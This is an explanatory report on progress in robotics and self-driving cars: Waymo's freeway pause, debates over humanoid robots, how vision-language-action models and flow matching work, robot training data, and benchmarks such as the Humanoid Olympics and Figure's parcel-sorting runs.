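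Waymo is now in trouble on freeways. It began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, a goal it had held since 2009. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, after three drove into an active construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

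This was Waymo's second such pause of the year. The first, in May, followed similar incidents, and the new incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the company has also recalled about 4,500 cars. Earlier recalls, in December 2025 and June 2026, covered about 3,000 and 3,900. If each recall covered roughly the whole fleet, Waymo has grown by about half in a year but still has only a few thousand cars, 17 years after the project began.

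People still help those cars. Brooks lists three groups: agents who talk to passengers, staff who can tell a car in difficulty to, for example, turn left instead of right, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open.

Lee concludes that physical technology always takes longer than expected. He says Waymo basically has working self-driving technology but will still need years to build factories and win approval before most taxis are driverless. Cotra blames the delay mainly on weak cognition, which better AI can fix.

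The freeway incidents lend some support to both Cotra and Lee. A car that drives between traffic cones has working wheels and brakes but lacks judgement, which fits Cotra's diagnosis. But roadworks are common, and Waymo has had 17 years and enormous amounts of data to deal with them, which supports Lee's warning that nobody can predict when the last failures will disappear.

Humanoids have one disadvantage that self-driving cars did not. Manufacturers had already spent a century making cars cheap and durable, and garages everywhere could repair them, whereas robot makers have to develop the body and the repair network along with the AI. But household robots have the advantages Levine listed, such as better machine perception and mistakes they can correct. The time self-driving cars have taken is therefore a rather pessimistic guide to how long robots will take to master household chores,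 though a better guide to how long they will take to run a life-support plant.

### Specialised machines with human helpers

Lee also doubts that most employers will want a humanoid. For most tasks, he says, a simpler robot that is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair can already do 90% of the work. A person only has to bring it a box of parts, so it doesn't need to walk. He expects that share to rise to 95% to 99%, with people and robots still complementing each other for a long time.

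Moravec made much the same argument about factories in 1984. An arm on an assembly line repeatedly meets nearly identical conditions, so a method that handles the common cases efficiently is better than a more expensive general method that also handles rare ones. Goldberg's company works this way. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels. They drop one a few times an hour, and a person helps out. According to Understanding AI, conventional automation already handles most of the individual tasks that would be worth training a robot to do.

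It is hard for a humanoid to compete on cost with simple machines that share a helper. As an invented example, suppose a helper costs $30 an hour and looks after 15 machines, which adds $2 an hour to the cost of each. A humanoid that replaces both the machine and the helper must then cost no more than $2 an hour more than the simple machine, and legs, hands and a large battery may well cost more than that.

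The argument is strongest where the work is brought to the machine. In the stranger's cellar there is no production line to bolt an arm to, and most of the job is the walking, reaching and improvising that Lee would leave to a helper. The argument also explains why employers might not buy humanoids better than it explains why nobody could build them. Weak demand would leave less money for development, but for now companies are investing heavily anyway. The costs would also compare very differently on Mars, where a helper would be very expensive.

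Self-sufficiency would mean doing without human helpers too, which Lee thinks would be hard because the last 1% of the work is scattered across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one awkward job, that person has to be at the mine. Cotra asked whether millions of robots could keep an AI population going with only thousands of people. Lee said no. He wasn't sure how many people it would take, but at one point suggested tens of millions.

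Lee accepts that AI could take over the thinking much sooner. If people were willing to wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they were told, an AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with this. In his view, the main obstacle is building a cheap, capable body, so AI could improve a lot without changing his forecast.

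### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee expects one kind of thinking to stay difficult for AI, the kind that relies on tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because the tacit knowledge of thousands of workers in Taiwan would be gone. AI systems that have learned mostly from text would lack that knowledge too.

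Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge for profit. Lee questioned how profitable a factory without workers would be if it saved their salaries but made chips no faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wondered whether they were hard to build in America because of a shortage of expertise rather than manual workers.

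If he is right about that, companies have even more reason to capture the expertise, which supports Cotra's argument. He also imagines all the experts disappearing overnight, but in practice companies would automate while the experts were still at work and could show a machine, or the engineers training it, what they do. The threat is greatest in the obscure supply-chain jobs that Collier asked about, where nobody would earn much by recording what the workers know.

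The need for tacit knowledge is also a weaker objection to general labour capability than to self-sufficiency. A competent new employee also lacks this knowledge and learns it from colleagues. A robot at level 3 would only have to learn as well as the new employee does, and it would still have human colleagues to ask.

### What would change Lee's mind

Lee says he will watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, and particularly what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

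He treats the spread of humanoids as the early warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, he will conclude that people still play an essential part that is hard to replace. If employers can substitute humanoids for workers in a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more steps of chip and power production as a sign, whether or not it uses humanoids.

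Production figures alone could be misleading, because a company can make many robots that do little useful work. More informative measures would be how many hours of paid work each robot does between repairs and how much human help it needs in that time.

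## Whether the intelligence of language models carries over to physical work

Cotra thinks better AI could make existing robots useful, while Lee thinks the robots' bodies will hold them back. Language models have learned mostly from text and pictures, and Cotra's case requires that learning to be useful to a machine with hands. If it is, robots could improve almost as fast as chatbots have. If robots can learn physical work only from records of physical work, progress will depend on how fast companies can collect those records.

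Experiments since 2025 suggest that both are partly true. Knowledge of words, objects and the usual order of steps carries over fairly well. Robots have to learn the skill of moving things mostly from records of movement, but they can use a surprising variety of these, including videos of people.

### From camera images to movements

Most attempts to give a robot a language model's knowledge use a **vision-language-action model**. Developers start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, and train it further until it also outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a Google model that output movements as tokens, the units a language model uses for text.

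*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, describes a recent model of the same name in unusual detail. Suppose someone asks a robot running π0.7 to peel a cucumber.

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including a few frames from the previous seconds, along with the position of every joint and a text prompt. The prompt gives the whole task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler").
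2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, converts all this into an internal description of the scene and the task.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses that description to produce an **action chunk**, which is a list of 50 commands for the joints. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces a new chunk from fresh images.

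The robot's joints get a new command 50 times a second, while the model revises its plan two or three times a second. Planning commands in chunks makes small errors less likely to build up, and replacing each chunk before it finishes lets the robot respond if an object, such as a cucumber, rolls away.

Training is mostly imitation learning from recordings that pair camera images and joint positions with a teleoperator's commands. π0.7 also learned from clumsy and failed attempts. People graded these from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and these labels became part of the prompt. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

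As the company added worse recordings of laundry folding, a model trained with the grades kept improving, while a model trained without grades could get worse. Any working robot produces failed attempts, so a method that can learn from them has much more data to use.

### Flow matching

A joint can move by any amount, and there is often more than one good way to move it. If a bottle stands in front of a cup, half the demonstrators might reach round the bottle to the left and half to the right. A network that minimises its average error will learn the average of the two routes and push the hand into the bottle. **Flow matching**, the usual method in the leading models, avoids this by turning random numbers into a movement in several small steps.

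In training, the program takes a demonstrated action chunk *a* and an equally long list of random numbers, the noise *ε*. It picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstrated action. As *τ* rises, *x* moves in a straight line from one to the other, and its rate of change is *a* − *ε*. The network receives *x* and *τ*, together with the information about the scene and the instruction, and outputs an estimate *v* of that rate. Training reduces the squared error:

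‖*v* − (*a* − *ε*)‖²

When the robot is working, it has no demonstrated action to copy. The program draws fresh noise, then repeatedly gets an estimate *v* from the network and moves the noise a small distance in that direction. π0.7 does this in five steps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that also takes five steps, adding 0.2 × *v* at each one.

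If a joint should turn by 4 degrees and the noise is −1, the correct rate is 4 − (−1) = 5. Each of five steps then adds 1, taking the number from −1 to 4. In real use, the network's estimate of the rate changes from step to step. The early mixture is nearly all noise and fits many possible movements, so the best estimate is an average over them. Later mixtures lie closer to one route round the bottle than the other, and the estimates move them further towards it. The side the robot takes therefore depends on the noise it started with.

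Flow matching is a good way for a robot to produce movements like those in its training data, but it can't produce kinds of movement that the data lacks.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large models produce answers only a few times a second, but smooth movement needs commands tens of times a second. Action chunks, which put several commands in each answer, make up part of the difference. Many developers also split the work between a slow planner, often built from a language model, and a fast controller.

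Kadam and Parsa describe two ways of connecting a planner to a controller. In some systems, the planner passes a list of numbers that only the controller can use, and the developers train both together. In others, the planner writes something a person can read, such as "open the fridge door", and a separately trained controller carries it out.

Figure AI's humanoids, for example, separate planning from control. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow planner passes goals to a controller that runs 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third layer below these to control the whole body, so the planner doesn't have to choose footsteps or coordinate the arms with the legs.

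π0.7 uses written steps and adds pictures. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see a little later, and updates the drawing every four seconds or whenever the step changes. "Open the fridge door" leaves out where the gripper should hold the handle, and a picture can show it. The controller then has to find the movement that leads from the present view to the drawn one.

The division matters for the argument between Cotra and Lee because the two parts can improve at different speeds. If the planner writes in words, developers can fairly easily replace it with a newer language model, so the planner can improve as fast as language models do. A better planner does not improve the controller's touch. In the stranger's cellar, a good planner might work out from the manual which cover to remove first, but the controller would still have to free the seized bolt.

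### The shortage of physical data

Training robot controllers requires records of movement, which are far scarcer than text and pictures. Goldberg estimated in 2025 that the gap is 100,000 years of data. 10,000 robots working day and night could close it in ten years. At a more realistic 20 hours a day, they would record about 8,300 years of experience each year and need 12 years. If the fleet also doubled every year, it would take less than four years.

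In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk described a plan for Tesla to have at least 10,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in the real world. The results would help correct a simulator that trains many more virtual robots. The plan depends on Tesla building that many robots that work well enough to practise.

Goldberg's figure is a questionable measure of how much data robots need. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't contain comparable amounts of information, and nobody knows how many hours of handling objects a general-purpose robot requires. The variety of the data also matters, perhaps more than the quantity. Kadam and Parsa describe tests of Google's early model RT-1 that showed this. Ai and colleagues also found that π0.7 did much worse at short tasks it hadn't trained on when they removed the most varied fifth of its robot data than when they removed a random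 fifth.

The estimate also counts only robot data, and companies have started recording people instead. Xiaomi gave workers handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's gripper with a handle added. The workers used them in homes, shops, offices and factories, recording more than 100,000 hours of real tasks, along with video from cameras they wore. A vision-language model then took about two weeks to describe how the grippers and objects moved in every short clip. Xiaomi still needed about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, to adapt the model trained on these recordings to robot arms and ordinary instructions.

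Figure has dispensed with the grippers and pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs through a phone app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the app takes in 30 minutes of video every second. That comes to 4.9 years of human work a day, or about 1,800 years a year, before the company throws out poor and repetitive clips. At that rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years of video in 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times the scale. If that means 100 times as much video, the same collection would take about seven months.

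| Source of experience | Amount | In years of continuous recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperated robots, for π0 (2024) | about 10,000 hours | 1.1 |
| Video of people, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 hours | 2.3 |
| Handheld grippers, for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 hours | over 11 |
| Figure's video app | 30 minutes every second | 1,800 added each year |
| An imagined fleet of 10,000 robots | 73 million hours a year | 8,300 added each year |
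| Goldberg's comparison for text and images | about 880 million hours | 100,000 |

The hours in different rows aren't equally useful. Teleoperation records the commands that moved a real robot, which are what a controller has to produce, but every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. AgiBot's data factory in Shanghai can add hours only by adding both. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also describes teleoperated recordings as covering a narrow range of tasks and places.

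Video is cheap and varied, but it doesn't record force. A film of a plumber loosening a seized bolt shows a hand and spanner barely moving until the bolt suddenly turns, but not what the plumber felt, which guided how hard to pull and when to stop. Sensors worn by workers, such as those Asimov pays people to wear, could supply some of this information if they measure pressure as well as movement.

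### Practising in simulators and world models

Simulators can supply practice quickly, with exact figures for every force. How much their "blind gymnast" problem matters depends on the skill. Figure trained Helix 02's whole-body layer entirely in simulation, and it worked on the real robots. Balance suits simulation because engineers know the weight of each limb and the strength of each motor. A crumpled towel or a rusty screw thread is harder to simulate because engineers would have to guess at properties that vary from one object to the next.

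World models can control a robot as well as generate practice scenes. A **world-action model** is a single system that both predicts the next few moments of video and chooses the robot's movements.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a world action model can learn by watching. They took four groups of simulated tasks, trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each group in turn. With no data from the missing group, the model succeeded 6% of the time. When its video half had also trained on recordings of the missing tasks, without the robot's commands, it succeeded 70% of the time.

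The model gained this benefit only if the part choosing the movements could use the prediction while the robot was acting. A version without that connection reached 6% even after training on the videos. Surprisingly, one pass over pure noise gave nearly all the benefit, so the prediction didn't have to become a clear picture and the method needs much less computation to run.

This result is encouraging for the idea that robots will learn from repair videos, but the test was an easy case. It used only short, simulated tasks from one benchmark. A real repair video shows human hands, filmed from an awkward angle, doing work that may depend on force.

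### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Epoch AI advises against assuming transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it, because most demonstrations use robots adapted to one task in one setting. Several companies have now tested for transfer, and some of their experiments also distinguish between what robots learn from text and photographs and what they learn from movement.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an important early model, controlled two-armed wheeled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots in homes. The rest included recordings of other robots, laboratory tasks, spoken instructions, and pictures and text from the web.

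Physical Intelligence then removed these sources one at a time. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and other places was important for success in new homes. Web data had no statistically significant effect on overall success, but it did help with objects that the robot data lacked, mainly by helping the robot identify which object to pick up.

Xiaomi's experiment is easier to interpret because the company changed only the amount of movement data. Its engineers trained versions of the same vision-language model on between zero and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. They then adapted every version to robots in the same way and tested each one in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

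Without gripper recordings, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. Its success rate rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings and to 75% with 20,000 hours. The improvement was greatest on the shoes, from zero to 75%. The gains slowed as the data grew, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 hours still added 6 percentage points. Doubling the model's size from 5 to 10 billion parameters added only 4 points.

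A model trained on a vast amount of text and pictures, plus some robot data, failed completely with shoes. The missing skill came from about two years of recorded handling, a tiny fraction of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

In 2025, Toyota Research Institute studied a related question, whether training on many tasks helps a robot with a particular one. It trained models on almost 1,700 hours of varied robot data and compared them with models trained from scratch on a single task, using about 1,800 blind trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. After further training on a task, the broadly trained models usually did better, and they could learn new tasks with three to five times less data. Without the further training, their results were mixed, so they still needed training on each new task.

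Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, in September 2026, is the most interesting case because the model, unlike its predecessor, didn't start from a language model. Figure started it with random numbers and trained it on Index, the collection of human videos, and then on recordings of three chores: tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. None of the toys, towels or bedding in the test had appeared in the training for those chores.

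Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring before the trials began, used one unchanged version of the model for each chore, and gave no credit for a partly finished job. To pass the toy test, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy.

A second model with the same design, trained on the same chore recordings but not the human videos, completed 9% of whole tasks, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports 420 trials in total, with success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. The rate for toys may be low mostly because the job is long, since a robot that gets each toy right 94% of the time will clear 14 of them about 42% of the time.

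The experiment shows that watching people can teach a robot something it can use in an unfamiliar house. It doesn't show that language models are useless for this, since Figure didn't test a version of Helix 2.5 that started from one. Index also comes with written captions, so the model learned from some language. The chores weren't new either, since Figure had already trained the robot to make beds elsewhere, so the result is only about new places and objects.

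Physical Intelligence found that human video becomes more useful as the robot data improves. In models trained on little robot data, the internal representations of human and robot recordings stayed far apart. The company reports that they lined up once the robot data was larger and more varied, even though the human videos hadn't changed. Human video may therefore make robot data more valuable instead of replacing it. Navigation seems to need less robot data. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone.

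### Unfamiliar jobs

Level 3 requires new tasks as well as new places, and the results there are weaker. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, it usually succeeds 60% to 80% of the time.

In their most impressive result, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms that had no laundry recordings. The company had recorded shirt folding on much shorter and lighter arms. The model succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms. It also adapted its movements to the new arms. Operators had tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth with the small arms, but π0.7 came straight down with the large ones, which suits their position over the table.

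The operators would presumably have improved with practice, so the comparison is with a skilled person's first attempts. The result still supports Cotra's case. If a controller's skill can transfer to a new body without new recordings, a company that improves its robot's arms won't have to collect its data again.

New tasks that take several minutes are harder. π0.7 could do short new tasks straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, but it couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to coach it through each step with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then used the coaching to train the planner, and the robot did about as well without a coach as it had with one.

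Coaching by voice is close to how people teach each other, and nobody had to record new movements. But the company needed coaching sessions and another round of training, which is more than the brief instruction a worker gets. The appliances also may not have been entirely new. Similar ones appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company. Ai and colleagues admit that with a dataset this large, they can't be sure which tasks are truly unseen.

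On RoboCasa365, a simulated test, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports success rates for its model of 80% on single skills, 57% on combinations of skills seen in training, and 32% on new combinations. The best earlier model listed reached 15% on the new combinations, and π0.5 reached 1%. Recombining known skills is therefore still a serious weakness, but models are improving at it fast.

A robot can learn a completely new task from quite little training data. Xiaomi's robot succeeded 75% of the time on four new tasks, including refilling a printer, after an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations for each. The π0.5 model reached 40% with the same data. Xiaomi ran only ten trials per task, so these figures are rough. Ten hours of demonstrations is worthwhile for an employer with a thousand printers to refill, but if one old pump needs a single repair, doing the repair would be quicker than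 teaching a robot to do it.

### What a language model contributes

A language model most clearly helps a robot by interpreting what a person wants. π0.7 can respond correctly to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", although the robot recordings it was trained on mostly use plainer instructions. It can also follow an instruction that goes against the patterns in its training data, which included many examples of moving food from the fridge to the microwave but none of the reverse. It succeeded at the reverse task only when given pictures from the image generator, which had been trained on images and videos from the web.

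Reasoning in words can improve a robot's movements as well. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that has the OpenVLA model write out its plan, the current step and the positions of objects before it acts. This raised its success rate by 28 percentage points without additional robot data. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also alternates written reasoning with movement, and can transfer skills between two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid.

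But a language model can be good at desk work and still be poor at directing a machine around an office, as a 2025 test called Butter-Bench showed. The company Andon Labs put general language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them errands such as finding and delivering a packet of butter. The robot could already drive, and it had no hands, so the test was almost entirely about judgement. The best model scored 40%, against an average of 95% for people, and planning movements through space was one of the main weaknesses. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the 40% is out of date.

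In the stranger's cellar, a language model would probably help a robot a lot before it touched the pump. The robot could use it to interpret the owner's complaint, identify the pump's model, read the manual and list the steps. The robot's ability to turn a spanner would come from records of people and robots handling things, and the results from π0.7 and Helix 2.5 suggest that some of that skill would carry over to an unfamiliar house.

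There is much less evidence about how well a robot would cope when the repair goes wrong. The tests of π0.7, Helix 2.5 and Xiaomi's model mostly used household chores and packing jobs, in which a robot rarely has to find out why a machine won't start or judge how hard it can pull before a bolt shears. Cotra expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to learn such things by trial and error. Language models already do this with software, where a failed attempt does little harm and an error message often shows what went wrong. Nobody has yet shown that the same ability lets a robot learn an unfamiliar repair in a handful of attempts when it has only one pump and one set of bolts.

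## How today's robots compare with human workers on real tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published by Epoch AI in February, assesses robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Rivière and Denain defined each task fairly strictly, took the best robot of any shape, and reviewed the evidence on its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is whether it still works after a change such as someone moving the shelves. An employer choosing between a robot and a person would want to know all four. The assessment leaves out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which are most of the industrial robots now at work.

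They then gave each task one of five grades.

| Grade | What robots had shown | Tasks at this grade in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assemble flat-pack furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
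| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in a controlled setting | Sort parcels on a conveyor; fold laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carry a person around a large building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Pick and place varied items; inspect things underwater |

No household task had reached even a pilot. The only handling task in full commercial use was picking and placing, mostly in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows items and takes them out of storage at close to human speed, and it grips a bag of sweets more gently than a book. When it can't handle an item, it alerts a person. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that similar machines succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

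The furniture task, at the bottom of the scale, required a robot to build a dressing table it had not trained on, taking no more than four times as long as a person. The nearest attempt was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position. It could handle only one kind of plank, and a person drove all the screws. Cooking robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but nobody had shown a general-purpose robot making pasta or a salad.

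Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving. A robot crossing a room can stray 10 cm from its path and still arrive, but if it reaches for a glass and misses by 10 cm, it grasps nothing. A robot submarine can inspect a cable in deep water because small errors rarely matter there, even though the environment is harsh. Small errors matter more in a warehouse, but its owner can arrange the shelves, lighting and containers to suit the machine. A family kitchen and the stranger's cellar are neither controlled nor forgiving.

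A robot's high score in one fixed setting is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. The model that did best in tidy, standard scenes succeeded 77.8% of the time there but 1.9% of the time in randomised ones. An older model, π0.5, fell much less, from 70.7% to 46%.

The 14 tasks are not a fair sample of human work. Rivière and Denain chose them partly because companies had published enough demonstrations to judge, and their underwater task requires no handling of objects. Much of the evidence also came from the companies selling the robots.

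### Which grades later results have overtaken

Robots' performance has changed most in parcel sorting. In February, the best evidence was an hour of unedited video of a Figure humanoid sorting parcels with about 95% accuracy, roughly four times slower than an average worker. By May, Figure's robots were almost as fast as a person. But they were working in Figure's own building, so that run doesn't meet the definition of a pilot and doesn't change the grade.

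The case for a higher grade is stronger for tidying a bedroom, since Helix 2.5 has now made beds and put away toys in unfamiliar homes. If Tau Robotics' humanoid does most of the work itself on its paid cleaning visits, some household cleaning has reached the pilot stage.

For cooking, Rivière and Denain required a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no system had tried. In August the start-up Generalist announced a model that can do a new task after one human demonstration. Understanding AI reports that Skild AI soon announced that its model could learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from a single video. Neither company showed a robot learning recipes, but both have now tried teaching robots from very few examples.

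The low grades for furniture assembly and wiring the inside of a computer look more reliable, because both jobs combine precise handling with a long plan, and robots are still weak at new combinations of skills. Chen and colleagues also report results from 18 physical tasks, with ten attempts at each. In August the best model on the leaderboard for these tasks, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its attempts. It dates from 2025, so newer models might well do better.

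*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a similarly low success rate from Stanford's AI Index. By contrast, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Napkins are among the easiest household items to fold, so the two results are compatible. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were tested.

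### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing 15 chores and offered medals to the first robots that could do them. The rules in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* require an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

Holson chose chores that he thought existing methods couldn't handle. Robots had little control of individual fingers, almost no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. These limits don't prevent a robot from folding a towel, but Holson expected them to prevent it from using a key or spreading peanut butter.

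| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed in January 2026 | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed in January 2026 |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
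| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: Xingdong Era, April 2026 |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence announced its ten successes on 22 December, about three and a half months after Holson issued the challenge. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11, presumably because its robot also peeled an orange. The robot used a metal tool to do so, which broke the rules, so the company doesn't count that task. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted to drop the keys into its hand and have it manage with that hand alone.

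Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company's robot had no force sensors, but a camera near the fingers let the model see the bread squash under the knife, and that was apparently enough. He also shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

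The robots in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) were still much worse than people. Their average success rate was 52%. They completed 72% of the work on average, so failed attempts got roughly 40% of the way. Almost every task took them four to ten times as long as it takes a person.

Each task also needed its own training, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. For the sock, the company used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. Its engineers gave the same training to an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data before, and it did not complete any of the tasks.

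This was impressive as a test of how quickly a robot can learn a chore that someone else has chosen, but much weaker evidence about whether it could do the chore in another house. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, light or sock, and that each step towards generality seemed to need about ten times more data.

In January 2026 Holson published 15 harder tasks, including these:

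- catch a thrown egg, and fry one without breaking the yolk;
- hammer a nail flush with the wood, and throw a yo-yo;
- make a bed, and put on a duvet cover within 46 minutes;
- open a granola bar, and sort a hand of playing cards while holding it;
- carry a coffee table through a door with a person, and take out the rubbish.

Many of these tasks need speed or strength, and some need the robot to walk and handle something at the same time. Holson pointed out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that none of his earlier tasks had required fast movement.

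By early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Making a bed may be the first to be solved, since Helix 2.5 already succeeds more often than not, although Holson's version also requires a top sheet and decorative pillows. At a robot sports event in Beijing in August, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has. But the humanoids there struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

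Robots have continued to complete tasks from the older list. In April the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported that its robot had peeled an orange using only its hands. The robot also beat Physical Intelligence's times by 25% on the key task and 30% on the sock task, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

By January, robots had done 12 of the first 15 tasks, counting the easier version of the key task, but they apparently did none of the next 15 in more than seven months after that. The second set is harder, and companies may not have tried it, since the prize is only a medal. Even so, it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the first three months.

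### Long runs at work

Holson's rules reward a single success, but an employer needs a robot that succeeds all day. Figure has run two well-known tests of this.

In May 2026, Figure had its humanoids sort parcels on a live YouTube broadcast. The company had planned an eight-hour test but decided to continue until something failed, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. The robots ran for 191 consecutive hours, or almost eight days. Each parcel slid down a chute, and a robot had to place it on a conveyor with its label facing down. During the first 64 hours, they handled one about every 2.9 seconds. A human worker won a sorting contest against the robots by 12,924 parcels to 12,732, a margin of about 1.5%.

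Figure controlled much of the setup in advance. The conveyor was a loop inside its own building, so the same parcels kept coming back. Other robots waited nearby and took over when the working one needed power. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship regarded the demonstration as a test of reliability, not of realistic throughput. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied online speculation that a remote operator was helping.

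A live broadcast is still better evidence than an edited film, because viewers could see the robots misjudge grips and drop bags. These mistakes didn't end the run. Figure's explanation, as reported by Fox News, is that a robot that gets stuck can reset itself or hand over to another robot.

The earlier test, described in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, was an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a welding fixture, to within 5 mm. They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) puts the number of robots at two.

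Figure's targets were to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and need no human intervention during a shift. It published these targets but not the rates it achieved. The totals work out to an average of about 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so they could still have met the 84-second target.

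At that pace a ten-hour shift has about 240 cycles, and a robot that got exactly 99% of them right would get two or three wrong. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to reach zero interventions.

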